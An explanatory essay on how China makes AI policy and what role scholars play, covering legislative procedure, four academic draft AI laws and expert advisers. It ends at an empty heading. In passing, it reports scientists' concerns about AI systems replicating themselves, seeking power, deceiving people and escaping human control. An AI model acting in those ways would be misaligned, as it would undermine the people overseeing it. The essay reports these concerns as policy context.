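# Chinese scholars and expert advisers in the making of China's AI policy

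## How China makes AI rules, and where scholars come in

China regulates artificial intelligence mostly through rules that government agencies write. As of November 2026 the country had no national AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), though officials had just promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one. Chinese law professors have already published complete draft AI laws, and scientists and policy scholars sit on committees that advise the government. Some observers think scholars supply much of the content of Chinese AI policy, while others think leaders and agencies decide, and scholars explain the decisions afterwards or refine the details. Judging between these views requires knowing who makes rules in China and at what points outsiders can influence them.

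### Who makes the rules

The Communist Party has authority over the whole process. Article 3 of the National People's Congress (NPC)'s *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) puts all legislation under Party leadership, and the clause has practical force. The NPC Standing Committee's annual work plan, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), commits the committee to report major questions that arise in lawmaking to the Party's central leadership and ask for instructions. Under the Party, different state bodies make three kinds of binding national text.

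Laws rank highest. The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, meets once a year, and its Standing Committee reviews and passes most laws between sessions. The State Council (China's cabinet), the Supreme People's Court, a special committee of the Congress or any ten members of the Standing Committee may submit a bill, but a professor may not. The Standing Committee normally reviews a bill at three of its meetings before voting and opens the draft to public comment for at least 30 days. The three reviews usually take six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature.

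Administrative regulations come next. The State Council issues them over the premier's signature. NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council’s Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025) describes the four steps that come first: a project gets onto the agenda, an agency drafts the regulation, the Ministry of Justice reviews and revises it, and the State Council's leaders decide on it. Between 2021 and 2025, the State Council sent the Standing Committee 60 bills and made or revised administrative regulations 165 times, according to figures that vice-minister of justice Wu Zeng gave in Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*.

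Departmental rules rank below both. Ministries and agencies issue them, alone or jointly, and the Legislation Law forbids these rules to add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a higher-ranking text. Most of China's binding AI rules are departmental rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator dating from 2014, leads on them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, said in a podcast interview that the state set up the CAC largely to bring the political content of the Chinese internet under control (Differentiated Understanding, *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*, 2026). Party and state are hard to separate at this level. A 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law confirmed that any body "prescribed by law" may issue departmental rules, and NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023)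 gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity.

Agencies can make departmental rules quickly. According to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, the CAC published its draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and four agencies signed the final version on 31 December. No legislature voted on it. For scholars, the difference between departmental rules and national laws probably matters more than any other in the system. An adviser whom one agency trusts might change a departmental rule by persuading a handful of officials, but a national law has to get past rival ministries, the Ministry of Justice, the Standing Committee and the Party centre, and any of them can remove an idea.

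Technical standards rank below the binding rules and are voluntary in name, but they matter in practice, as Ng (2024) explained in *AI Policy in China*, a talk for Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. The binding rules require developers of generative AI to assess the safety of their own services, and the content of those assessments largely followed a document from an official standards committee.

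### What a legislative plan commits anyone to

NPC Observer's archive shows that the Standing Committee has adopted a five-year legislative plan since 1993 and a yearly one since 2008. The State Council publishes a separate yearly list. Both lists for 2026 came out on 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). An entry on either list is not a promise of a law, though it is easy to mistake for one, and this has been especially true for AI.

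China's five-year legislative plans need approval from the Party's central leadership and sort projects into three categories in descending order of priority (NPC Observer, 2023). NPC Observer (2023) describes the plans as somewhat closer to binding authority than to mere recommendation. During the previous two Congresses, legislators reviewed bills for an average of about 75% of Category I projects and 25% of Category II projects, whether or not the bills passed. The current plan, which runs to 2028, has no numbered project on AI. It mentions AI in a closing paragraph of Category I, among broad areas where the Standing Committee may take up unlisted bills. An AI bill would therefore get priority if one were submitted, but nobody has committed to producing one.

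The yearly plans are looser still. The Standing Committee divides its list into bills already under review, bills due for a first review, and preparatory projects. Other bodies are to research and draft the preparatory projects, and the committee will review them if circumstances allow. AI was among these projects in 2026. NPC Observer wrote in 2025 that the State Council's yearly plans "aren't binding", but revised procedures in force since July 2026 require drafting departments to carry them out rigorously, a Ministry of Justice official told *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper (Zhang, 2026).

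An entry in the plan does show that China's leaders have agreed to work on the subject. Under its procedures as amended in 2017, the State Council published its plan only after the Party's Central Committee had also approved it. Table.Media's *State Council* (2026) reports that both the government and the Party approved the 2026 plan as well. But an entry is usually little more than a title, so a plan can put AI on the agenda without adopting any ideas about what the law should contain.

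### The policy funnel

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) proposed working backwards from finished rules, breaking them into their terms and requirements and tracing each to its origin. He drew the result as a "policy funnel" with four layers.

He calls the outermost layer real-world roots, meaning the economic, social and technological conditions that create a need for policy and limit what regulators can do about it. For example, ChatGPT's success set off the draft rules on generative AI, while worries about China's growth and its standing in AI held those rules back.

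Xi Jinping and Party ideology come next, and they determine what counts as a problem and which answers can be considered. In Sheehan's account, Xi sets the direction and acts as the final backstop. In a 2018 speech, for instance, Xi called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and left others to work out what that would require of a company.

The third layer is the "world of ideas", where Sheehan places academics and think tanks, along with AI scientists, journalists and corporate lobbyists. They propose policies and argue against other people's proposals. He considers this layer the most complex and often the most consequential, but says that public debate does not decide policy. Few participants will argue against the prevailing ideology, and the more politically sensitive a subject is, the less they can debate it. AI regulation has been more open to debate than most subjects. Sheehan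 tentatively suggests that this is because the questions are technical and new, and ministries and state companies have not yet spent decades defending positions on them.

In the last layer, the Party and state bureaucracies turn proposals into text. Scholars take part here too, as the CAC often uses experts from think tanks under other ministries when it writes a draft, and has those ministries co-sign at the end. Sheehan singles out several individual scholars, an institute at Tsinghua University, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry.

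Sheehan admits that the funnel is a little too neat. Proposals "pinball" back and forth between layers, and the order and weight of the layers change from case to case. His method also traces only provisions that were adopted. Rejected proposals leave no trace in the finished rules, so the method cannot show how often scholars fail. The model is also based on CAC rules about online content, which neither the State Council nor the NPC helped make. When Sheehan used it in 2023 to look ahead to a national AI law, he thought a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. China still had no such law by November 2026.

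### The rival picture

Sheehan developed the funnel partly to counter the common belief that Xi makes every important decision. That belief holds up well on some subjects. Xi gave feedback on plans to crack down on private tutoring, decided to cancel the stock-market listing of the finance company Ant Group, and tied himself personally to the zero-COVID policy. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had paid the same attention to AI rules. State media had not credited Xi with directing them, and the rules lacked the uncompromising approach to trade-offs that Sheehan associates with Xi's interventions.

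A more moderate version of this argument is harder to dismiss. It doesn't require a leader who micromanages, only that the important choices are made before experts are brought in. Much of Sheehan's own evidence fits it. In his account, the CAC brings an issue to the Party's Central Committee, the Central Committee approves it for regulation, and the CAC then drafts the rules with outside help. Ng also described the binding AI rules as responses to directives from the top. In a 2026 interview published by Differentiated Understanding, Sheehan said that around 2023 and 2024 the top leadership ordered a shift back towards economic development by giving a coordinating role to the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. He was reporting what others had told him, with some confidence, and the signatures on later rules support his account, as the commission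 began to appear second on the list. If he is right, the top leadership initiated the largest change in recent AI policy.

This view explains the details of regulations less well. The Party's worry about news feeds accounts for a regulation on recommendation algorithms, but not for its clauses protecting delivery workers' pay and rest. Sheehan traces those clauses to Chinese labour sociologists, whose research underlay a magazine article that caused a public outcry in 2020. A defender of this view could answer that the Party was already cracking down on big technology platforms in 2021 and would have welcomed any complaint against them. The finished text cannot rule that out.

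Both sides accept that leaders set the direction and agencies draft the rules, but they disagree about how much remains open once the direction is set. A broad goal such as "safe, reliable and controllable" leaves nearly everything open, including who must register an algorithm and who is liable when one does harm. A directive to set up a particular kind of registry would leave scholars only minor details to influence.

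### Ways in for a scholar

Some of the routes into this process have a footing in statute. Others run on habit and acquaintance.

- Commissioned research. Regulators ask policy analysts and technical institutes to explore options before drafting begins. For specialised subjects, Article 57 of the Legislation Law goes further and lets lawmakers invite experts to join in the drafting of a law, or entrust the drafting to a research institution outright.
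- Closed consultation. Officials circulate drafts to chosen experts and call them to meetings to test whether a provision would work. The results of such meetings on a bill go to the Standing Committee.
- Public comment, which is open to anyone. Scholars can use it to criticise an official draft in the open, and they did so energetically over the generative AI draft of 2023. The final version was much less restrictive.
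- Expert committees. One attached to the science ministry issued principles for AI governance in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, both under its own name and neither of them binding law.
- Articles in Party and state newspapers. These reach officials, but they are awkward evidence. The Party uses the same pages to announce its priorities and prepare the ground for measures to come, as Sheehan points out, so a professor's article may be a proposal or may be an explanation of something already settled.
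- Lectures to leaders. Premier Li Qiang presided over a State Council study session on AI in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). A scholar who speaks at such a session addresses the people who set the direction.
- Published draft laws. Two groups of academics wrote theirs after the State Council announced in June 2023 that it would prepare an AI law. These texts have no standing in the legislative procedure, and an official may copy from them or ignore them without telling anyone.

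In its 2026 plan, the Standing Committee says it will strengthen links with the China Law Society, leading think tanks and research institutes, and make more use of their research.

### Four questions for the evidence

Committee lists, job titles and reports of meetings can often show whether a scholar had access to policymakers. But access is especially easy to mistake for influence, since an agency may invite a professor to hear advice or just to be seen consulting an expert.

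Legislative plans and announcements record whether and when AI moved up or down the official agenda, but they seldom record who pushed for the change.

Uptake means that a scholar's proposal appeared in an official text after the scholar made it. Anyone can check for it by comparing the two texts, if both are public and reliably dated. A shared distinctive term or unusual legal device is stronger evidence of uptake than a shared call for safety and innovation.

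By far the hardest question is whether the result would have differed without the scholar, and it is the only one about influence in the full sense. Even when a scholar's proposal matches an official text perfectly, both may draw on the same source. Sheehan shows that Chinese academics, companies, journalists and state media all followed foreign debates on AI regulation closely, so a professor and an official could take the same idea from the EU in the same month. Scholars also limit their proposals to what they expect officials to accept, so a match may only mean that they guessed correctly. And where the scholar helped to write the agency's draft, there may be no separate proposal to compare it with.

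In a more open system, researchers would consult earlier drafts, memoranda and the objections of the ministry that lost the argument. In China, an agency that drafts an administrative regulation must send the Ministry of Justice the dissenting views on its main issues along with the text, but it does not publish them. Sheehan told Differentiated Understanding that how the agencies settle matters among themselves is "shrouded in secrecy". Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect signs of a scholar's influence. The strongest would be an agency that had publicly committed itself to one position, faced a scholar's specific objection, and then replaced its own draft wording with the scholar's.

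## The AI laws that scholars have drafted

Four groups of Chinese academics published complete draft AI laws between August 2023 and September 2026. As of 2026 the state had published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. For now the scholars' drafts are useful mainly as a record of what legal scholars would like an AI law to do. Their titles are nearly identical, but their provisions differ.

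### The CASS draft

The first of the scholars' drafts came from a team under Zhou Hui, a law researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a large state research body. Concordia AI organised the English translation, DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). DigiChina is a Stanford University project that follows Chinese technology policy.

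The draft requires a government permit for AI products and services on a "negative list". For everything else, the provider only has to file a description of the product and its own safety assessment with the authorities within ten working days of launch.

Under Article 24, a company would need a permit before starting research and development on a listed product, not just before selling it. The applicant would have to be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and would need, among other things, specialists in human supervision, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. The regulator would have 45 days to decide after accepting an application, and could extend that once by ten days. If the company later improved the technology in a way that changed the risk, it would have to apply again. Working without a permit could cost it up to 4% of the previous year's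 revenue.

The law's effect would depend almost entirely on what goes on the list, which the drafters left to the regulator. The regulator would consider how much a system matters to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if somebody attacked it, tampered with it or obtained it illegally. The text would allow a list of five narrow items or five hundred broad ones.

The regulator would be a new National AI Office, set up under Article 12. It would issue rules, monitor risks, investigate violations and summon companies for questioning. The same office would also be responsible for promoting AI development.

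The draft has a separate article on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Their developers would have to manage security risks, help companies downstream meet their duties, and stop serving any that seriously broke the law. They would also have to publish a yearly social responsibility report and set up an independent body, composed mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. These duties would apply whether or not the model is on the negative list.

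Article 4 makes it a general principle that humans can continuously supervise and control AI. Article 50 turns this into a concrete duty only for providers on the negative list, who must ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while their products run automatically.

Alongside its restrictions, the draft has a chapter on promoting AI through public computing power and shared data, a trial scheme that would let companies test products with reduced liability, and a list of minor violations that the office would not punish.

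Zhou Hui's team released version 2.0 of its draft law in April 2024. The new version kept the combination of a negative list and record-keeping, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and some were already advising the government on AI legislation.

Version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the most notable addition on governance was protection for whistleblowers. Article 70 would require companies to have internal channels for reporting serious dangers or violations, such as deliberate distortion of safety assessment results. Central government departments would open their own channels, and anyone who retaliated against a whistleblower would face penalties. The draft also expands the provisions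 on ethics review, where Version 1.0 only required developers and providers to follow existing national rules. Version 3.0 makes ethics a general principle, requires public-sector organisations that research, provide or use AI to set up review mechanisms, and encourages third parties to carry out reviews for small firms without a committee. Another new article would require the government to assess its existing rules and change or abolish those that hinder innovation or compromise safety.

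The newsletter nonetheless found that version 3.0 did not significantly refine the earlier safety proposals. It also said the whistleblower clause echoed draft legislation in California, so a similar clause in a Chinese statute would not necessarily have come from Zhou Hui's team.

### Objections from the DigiChina forum

In *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Webster and Zhou (2023) and four other contributors discussed version 1.0 in the month of its release. Two of them focused on the missing list. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, who liked the draft's flexibility, called it "hazy" on which capabilities count as high-risk. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could hold back the progress the drafters wanted to protect.

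Shi was also sceptical about the proposed National AI Office. The drafters hoped it would prevent what Chinese writers call "nine dragons governing the water", where several agencies claim authority over the same subject. China's privacy law had already given the CAC a coordinating role to fix this problem, but Shi found that supervision was still split between the CAC, the market regulator, the industry ministry and the police. A National AI Office would need concrete powers of its own, and the existing agencies would have to lose some of theirs. The second condition is much harder to meet, because academics drafting a law can't make a ministry give up its powers.

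Qiheng Chen thought the draft made real progress in dividing responsibility between the companies that develop models and those that sell products built on them. The CAC's generative AI rules had treated both as service providers. He criticised the draft for making no allowance for open-source models, whose developers may be researchers without the money for ongoing compliance work. By version 3.0, the team had defined open-source AI and given it favourable treatment on copyright.

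Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, pointed out that the draft overlaps with data protection law, which could leave companies with duplicate filings and assessments. The writer Johanna Costigan liked that it focused on present problems rather than distant catastrophe, and quoted Wang Jun, one of the drafters, who argued that clear obligations would improve the business environment. Jason Zhou instead saw the clauses on foundation models and human control as a sign that Chinese experts were moving towards international views on the risks of the most advanced systems. The text supports both readings, though only the human-control clause goes much beyond ordinary product regulation.

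### The CUPL draft

The second group published its draft in March 2024, days after the European Parliament voted for the EU's AI Act. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 96 articles built around a category called critical AI. The group had seven members from seven institutions, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) and an engineer from the industry ministry's think tank. The English text comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

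Under Article 50, AI is critical if it runs in critical information infrastructure, if it significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, or if it is a foundation model that has reached a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use. The draft gives no figure for that level. Other laws and regulations can add further types of critical AI. Developers and providers of critical AI would have to appoint a person responsible for safety, assess the risks at least once a year, report to the authorities, and keep an emergency plan. Providers would also have to register. Companies would need a licence only where another law or regulation already requires one. The draft does not create a new regulator. Existing departments would each supervise AI in their own field under a national coordination mechanism.

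Cheng Ying, the engineer, presented this restraint as the purpose of the proposal. She told the state-run Global Times that the EU has four risk levels and bans some uses outright, whereas the Chinese proposal focuses only on critical AI.

Liability follows the same division. If an ordinary AI product harms someone, the provider is liable if it failed in its duties under the law. The provider of critical AI is liable unless it can show that it was not at fault. If someone does damage with a product built on a foundation model, the people who built or used that product are liable. The foundation model's provider shares the liability only if it knew or should have known about illegal activity and did nothing, and providers of open-source models are exempt even then.

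Zhang and colleagues side firmly with developers on training data. Article 24 of their draft lets developers train on copyrighted material without permission or payment, provided that they use it for a purpose other than its original one, don't interfere with its normal use or unreasonably harm its owner, and conspicuously note the source. Version 3.0 of the CASS draft is less permissive. It lets developers of open-source models train on copyrighted material found online unless the creator opts out.

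The most unusual provisions concern insurance. The state would encourage companies to insure their AI products. The insurer could inspect a company's safety arrangements if the contract allowed it, recommend improvements in writing, and raise the premium or cancel the policy if the company neglected its safety duties. Injured people could claim directly from the insurer. Insurers would act as private safety inspectors at little cost to the state, but the scheme is voluntary, so a reckless company might not buy a policy.

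Article 77 covers general-purpose AI, which the drafters define by its broad cognitive capabilities. It would require developers to use "value alignment" techniques, which make a system act in line with human values, and to report the results of regular safety assessments to the authorities. Like the CASS draft's clause on human takeover, it addresses the risks of very capable systems.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, described the CASS draft as centralised and precautionary and the CUPL draft as flexible and tiered. Their names are also among the 30 on version 3.0 of the CASS draft, so they were not describing a rival's work. The contrast is fair on permits and the new office but fits the penalties poorly. Both drafts set a fine of up to 1 million yuan for a company that refuses to correct a violation. For serious cases, the maximum is 50 million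 yuan or a share of revenue, which is 4% under the CASS draft and 5% under the CUPL draft.

### Two more drafts in 2026

Scholars at Nanjing University Law School released the third draft on 9 April 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that it is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of its predecessors. Chen Kun, the draft's lead author, had proposed a basic law of principles alongside three separate statutes on risk, on innovation and on the public sector's use of AI. The draft is that basic law, and it is deliberately short, leaving the detail to lower-ranking rules.

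It does sort AI uses into clear levels of risk. Article 25 bans certain uses, including terrorism, the manipulation of minors, and unlawful discrimination or surveillance on a large scale. Article 26 defines high-risk activities, partly by field (such as courts, hiring and health care) and partly by what a system can do. Other articles divide duties among developers, providers, deployers and users, give rights to the people affected, and restrict the state's use of AI.

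Zhejiang University's draft followed on 24 September. Over nearly half a year, the team cut it from 174 articles to 99 and visited more than 20 companies, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). Companies had complained of duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. People interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) thought the draft addressed those complaints while still protecting users.

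Its theory is more original than its purpose. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, argues that AI is dangerous when three things don't fit together: how much a system can do by itself, how reliable its judgment is, and what people ask it to do. The idea had already appeared in June in *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*. The draft grades each of the three separately:

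- Capability has four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously.
- Reliability also has four, depending on such things as accuracy, recognition of abnormal inputs and how easily a human can take over.
- The task has low, ordinary or high impact. Anything that touches life and health, employment, justice or public safety counts as high by presumption.

A system that acts for long stretches without detecting its own errors may be harmless when it sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable when it doses patients. A fixed list of risky products would not distinguish between these uses. Sun would rather move a weak system to easier work than scrap it, though the draft still bans some applications outright, whatever their grade.

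Sun told Red Star News that more work is needed on how to test reliability, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the result of an assessment should affect liability. These omissions are serious because a company can check whether its product is on a list, but it cannot tell whether it meets a test of "fit" that has no threshold.

### One open model under four drafts

Suppose a Chinese company wants to release a powerful general-purpose model with open weights, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

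| Draft | Before release | After release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASS, version 1.0 | Safety testing; if the model is listed, a permit before development begins | Filing if unlisted; yearly public report in either case | National AI Office, plus the company's outside supervisors |
| CUPL | Nothing, if the model counts as free and open-source; otherwise a risk assessment | Registration and yearly assessments if the authorities designate it critical | Existing departments |
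| Nanjing | Duties that depend on the company's role | Also by role | Detail left to later rules |
| Zhejiang | An assessment for a particular version, use and setting | A new assessment when the system or task changes | Sun's account names no regulator |

Under the CASS draft, the company would have to know whether its model was on the list before starting to train. If it was, the company would have trouble complying with the human-control clause, because it can build an off switch into its own service but can't take over a copy running on a stranger's computer. Article 43 also requires it to cut off downstream developers who break the law, which it can't do if they run their own copies. A strict regulator could refuse every open release of a listed model on these grounds, while a lenient one could decide that the duties cover only the company's own service.

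The CUPL draft looks like the opposite extreme because Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI from the law entirely, but the exclusion may be narrower than that. Article 90 exempts open-source foundation models from shared liability, which would hardly be necessary if the law never applied to them. Perhaps the drafters had in mind open models that come with a paid licence. The draft also doesn't define "open-source", so a model whose developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data and code secret might not qualify. If such a model did fall under the law, it could still avoid critical status at first, because the test for foundation models includes scale of use and a newly released model has no users.

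The high-risk activities in the Nanjing draft include those involving systems capable of "cross-border diffusion" that may trigger systemic risk. A strong model that anyone abroad can download seems to fit this description, so releasing one would probably count as high-risk. The company's obligations in practice would then depend largely on rules that ministries have yet to write.

Sun's approach has a different problem. He grades a system against its task, but a general-purpose model has no particular task when it goes online. The developer could measure what the model can do and how reliable it is, but only the hospital or bank that installs it knows how it will be used. The natural solution is to have whoever deploys the model assess it for that use. This would suit developers, but it would leave thousands of deployers with a test they may not be able to run.

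So a company that might need a permit under one draft could have almost no duties under another, and an official could find scholarly support for either policy.

### Common ground and common sources

The four groups of drafters agree on a lot in general terms. All want obligations to rise with risk, and none proposes a licence for all AI or leaves the industry to regulate itself. Ng found provisions relevant to the safety of the most capable systems in both of the earlier drafts. Both 2026 drafts have a category of forbidden uses, as the EU's law does, which is a move away from the Chinese alternative to the EU that Cheng described in 2024.

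They disagree about who should decide. The CASS team would have a new office write a list, while Zhang Linghan's group would have existing departments designate critical systems. The Nanjing scholars put the categories in the statute, and Sun prefers a case-by-case assessment. Even within CASS, not everyone agrees that it is time for a single law. Zhi Zhenfeng, of its law institute, told Legal Daily (2026) that rules for separate fields should come first.

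The groups have also worked together. Zhou Hui and six of the seven CUPL drafters co-wrote a set of essays, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024). The journal's editors credited the two drafts with helping to make support for an AI law the mainstream view among academics, while disputes continued over its aims, structure and rules.

Both early drafts classify AI by its importance to "economic and social development" and by its potential harm to national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights, in nearly the same words. Their fines are also nearly the same. One team may have copied the other, or both may have worked from China's existing data laws. Official drafters would look at those laws first too, so if an official AI law used similar language, it would be hard to tell whether it came from the scholars' drafts.

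Some of the "scholars' proposals" may themselves have begun as officials' preferences. The Zhejiang team discussed its draft with ministries before publishing it, and government advisers worked on version 2.0 of the CASS draft. Some authors were not writing only for the Chinese government. The English edition of version 3.0 also has titles in French and Spanish, and Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe it in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* as a contribution to global AI governance.

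Scholars' drafts have had mixed influence on Chinese law. Academics usually produce two or three drafts before China passes an important law, according to Global Times, and Graham Webster, who introduced the DigiChina forum, says that some of these feed directly into the official text. He also recalls that a team including the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua drafted a privacy law in 2005 at a government office's request. The project stalled for years while technology and law changed, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

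Unusual provisions in an official bill would be the best evidence of which scholars influenced it. A contractual right for insurers to inspect AI companies would suggest fairly clearly that the bill drew on the CUPL draft, and separate grades for capability, reliability and task would suggest that it drew on Sun's work.

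## Advisers, their posts and the reports that map them

Most of the committee seats held by scientists and policy scholars who advise the government are on record, but what they say in meetings rarely becomes public. A published draft law, by contrast, shows exactly what its drafters want but gives them no role in policymaking.

Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, writes that scholars matter more in AI policy in China than in the United States. They tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and Chinese technology executives are less eager than American ones to shape the debate in public. But these scholars work within the political system. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, note that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line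 with national goals. Someone who openly opposed the leadership's direction would probably not get a seat on an advisory body.

### Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan

Xue Lan studies technology policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he heads the Institute for AI International Governance. He chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance when it issued its ethical norms in 2021. Singer and colleagues also call him an important external adviser to the State Council, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls him a "key adviser". Neither phrase is the name of a post, and such an adviser could be anyone from a formal appointee to someone officials consult occasionally.

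Xue still has an audience. In March 2026 he spoke on AI governance at the China Development Forum, alongside a former vice-minister of science, according to a summary by the China Development Research Foundation (2026). The State Council's think tank hosts the forum.

Xue sounds fairly alarmed about AI in his published work. In a 2024 article in *Science*, he and his co-authors warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. That year he also led the drafting of a paper on AI safety as a global public good, which called on governments to fund tools such as risk assessments and share them widely. He has signed two statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants at the March 2024 meeting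 in Beijing agreed on five "red lines" for AI systems: replicating or improving themselves autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and deceiving people.

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and safety. He belongs to the same science ministry committee and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for safety. He has served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI and warned the Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

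Zeng addressed most of his starkest warnings to foreign or international audiences. They show that Beijing tolerates these opinions in a prominent scientist, and perhaps finds them useful in diplomacy. They are much weaker evidence of what he tells officials at home.

Zhang Linghan, who led the CUPL draft, sat on the same UN body. The best evidence of her access to policymakers in China is a discussion of her group's draft. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) report in *The State of AI Safety in China*, written for Concordia AI, that officials from the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, the CAC and the foreign and science ministries attended. A meeting like this is better evidence than an official title because it connects particular agencies with a particular text.

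| Adviser | Post | Latest date or status |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | March 2026 |
| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | June 2025 |
| Xue Lan | Adviser to the State Council | October 2025 |
| Xue Lan | Chair of the science ministry's committee | 2021; described in the past tense by June 2025 |
| Zeng Yi | Member of the science ministry's committee | March 2025 |
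| Zeng Yi | Director of the Beijing safety institute | June 2025 |
| Zeng Yi | Member of the UN advisory body | Described in the past tense by June 2025 |
| Zhang Linghan | Member of the UN advisory body | May 2024 |

Of these posts, only Xue's deanship has a date in 2026. The others may have lapsed or changed hands.

A seat on a standards committee brings a scientist closer to the wording of rules than most advisory posts do. In 2026 a new AI safety working group at China's main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, began work under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. His vice-chairs come from bodies including the national cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Four days later TC260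 published its priorities for the year, which included the safety of AI agents. Zhou and the committee had probably been working on the same agenda already, since four days is very little time for a speech to change a committee's annual programme.

### The sentence about human control

In September 2021, Xue's committee issued six norms, including one to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan considers that norm the first hint that worries about the most advanced AI had reached Chinese policy.

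It is not publicly known who added the sentence, but the idea was already circulating among people close to government. By 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs now at Tsinghua, had led work on a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, began to mention safety in public talks around 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities. It argued that such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed people, and that the outcome would be catastrophic without countermeasures.

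Party leaders had also been calling for "controllable" AI for years, although Sheehan thinks they mainly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. The committee could have based its sentence on the scientists' fears or expanded the leaders' slogan, and it might well have chosen words that satisfied both groups.

The norms were non-binding guidance from a single ministry, so they had little force and did not necessarily reflect the views of the Party leadership. But their wording later appeared in statements by senior officials. In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international cooperation, which asks countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". A vice-minister of science made the same point at the British AI safety summit a few weeks later, and Foreign Minister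 Wang Yi repeated it in March 2024. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Xi was still using the phrase on his visit to Washington in September 2026.

This counts as uptake, and the match is close. But human control is one of the least distinctive ideas in AI safety, and by October 2023 Xi's staff could have found it in many foreign documents. The science ministry could also have passed its own phrase up without further help from the committee. All the later examples are diplomatic statements, so although the sentence went from a ministry's advisory committee to the head of state, it created no duty for any Chinese company by that route.

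### Two lectures to the Politburo

The Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders, holds regular study sessions at which an outside expert lectures, and it has devoted two of them to AI. Gao Wen lectured at the first, in 2018, and Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the second, in April 2025.

This is the best access any adviser gets. The official account of the 2025 session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take Xi's speech there as a sign that the experts behind CnAISDA, the Chinese safety network launched two months earlier, may be influencing the leadership.

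They may be right, but their evidence is weak. Zheng is not among the four people they profile as the network's builders. The language also has an older source within the Party. In July 2024 a plenum of the Central Committee, which sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The call appeared in a passage on emergency response and public safety, close to a demand for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in biosecurity. The 2025 wording looks like the same formula applied to AI, so officials could have written it before Zheng arrived.

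Knowing that Gao briefed the Politburo in 2018 is also not enough to tell what he said about AI's risks. His paper on catastrophic risk appeared three years later, so the leaders may not have heard any of its argument in the lecture. In November and December 2023 he published articles in newspapers of the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department, warning that AGI could lead to human extinction. But at a conference in July 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility.

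### How the advisers got their safety institute

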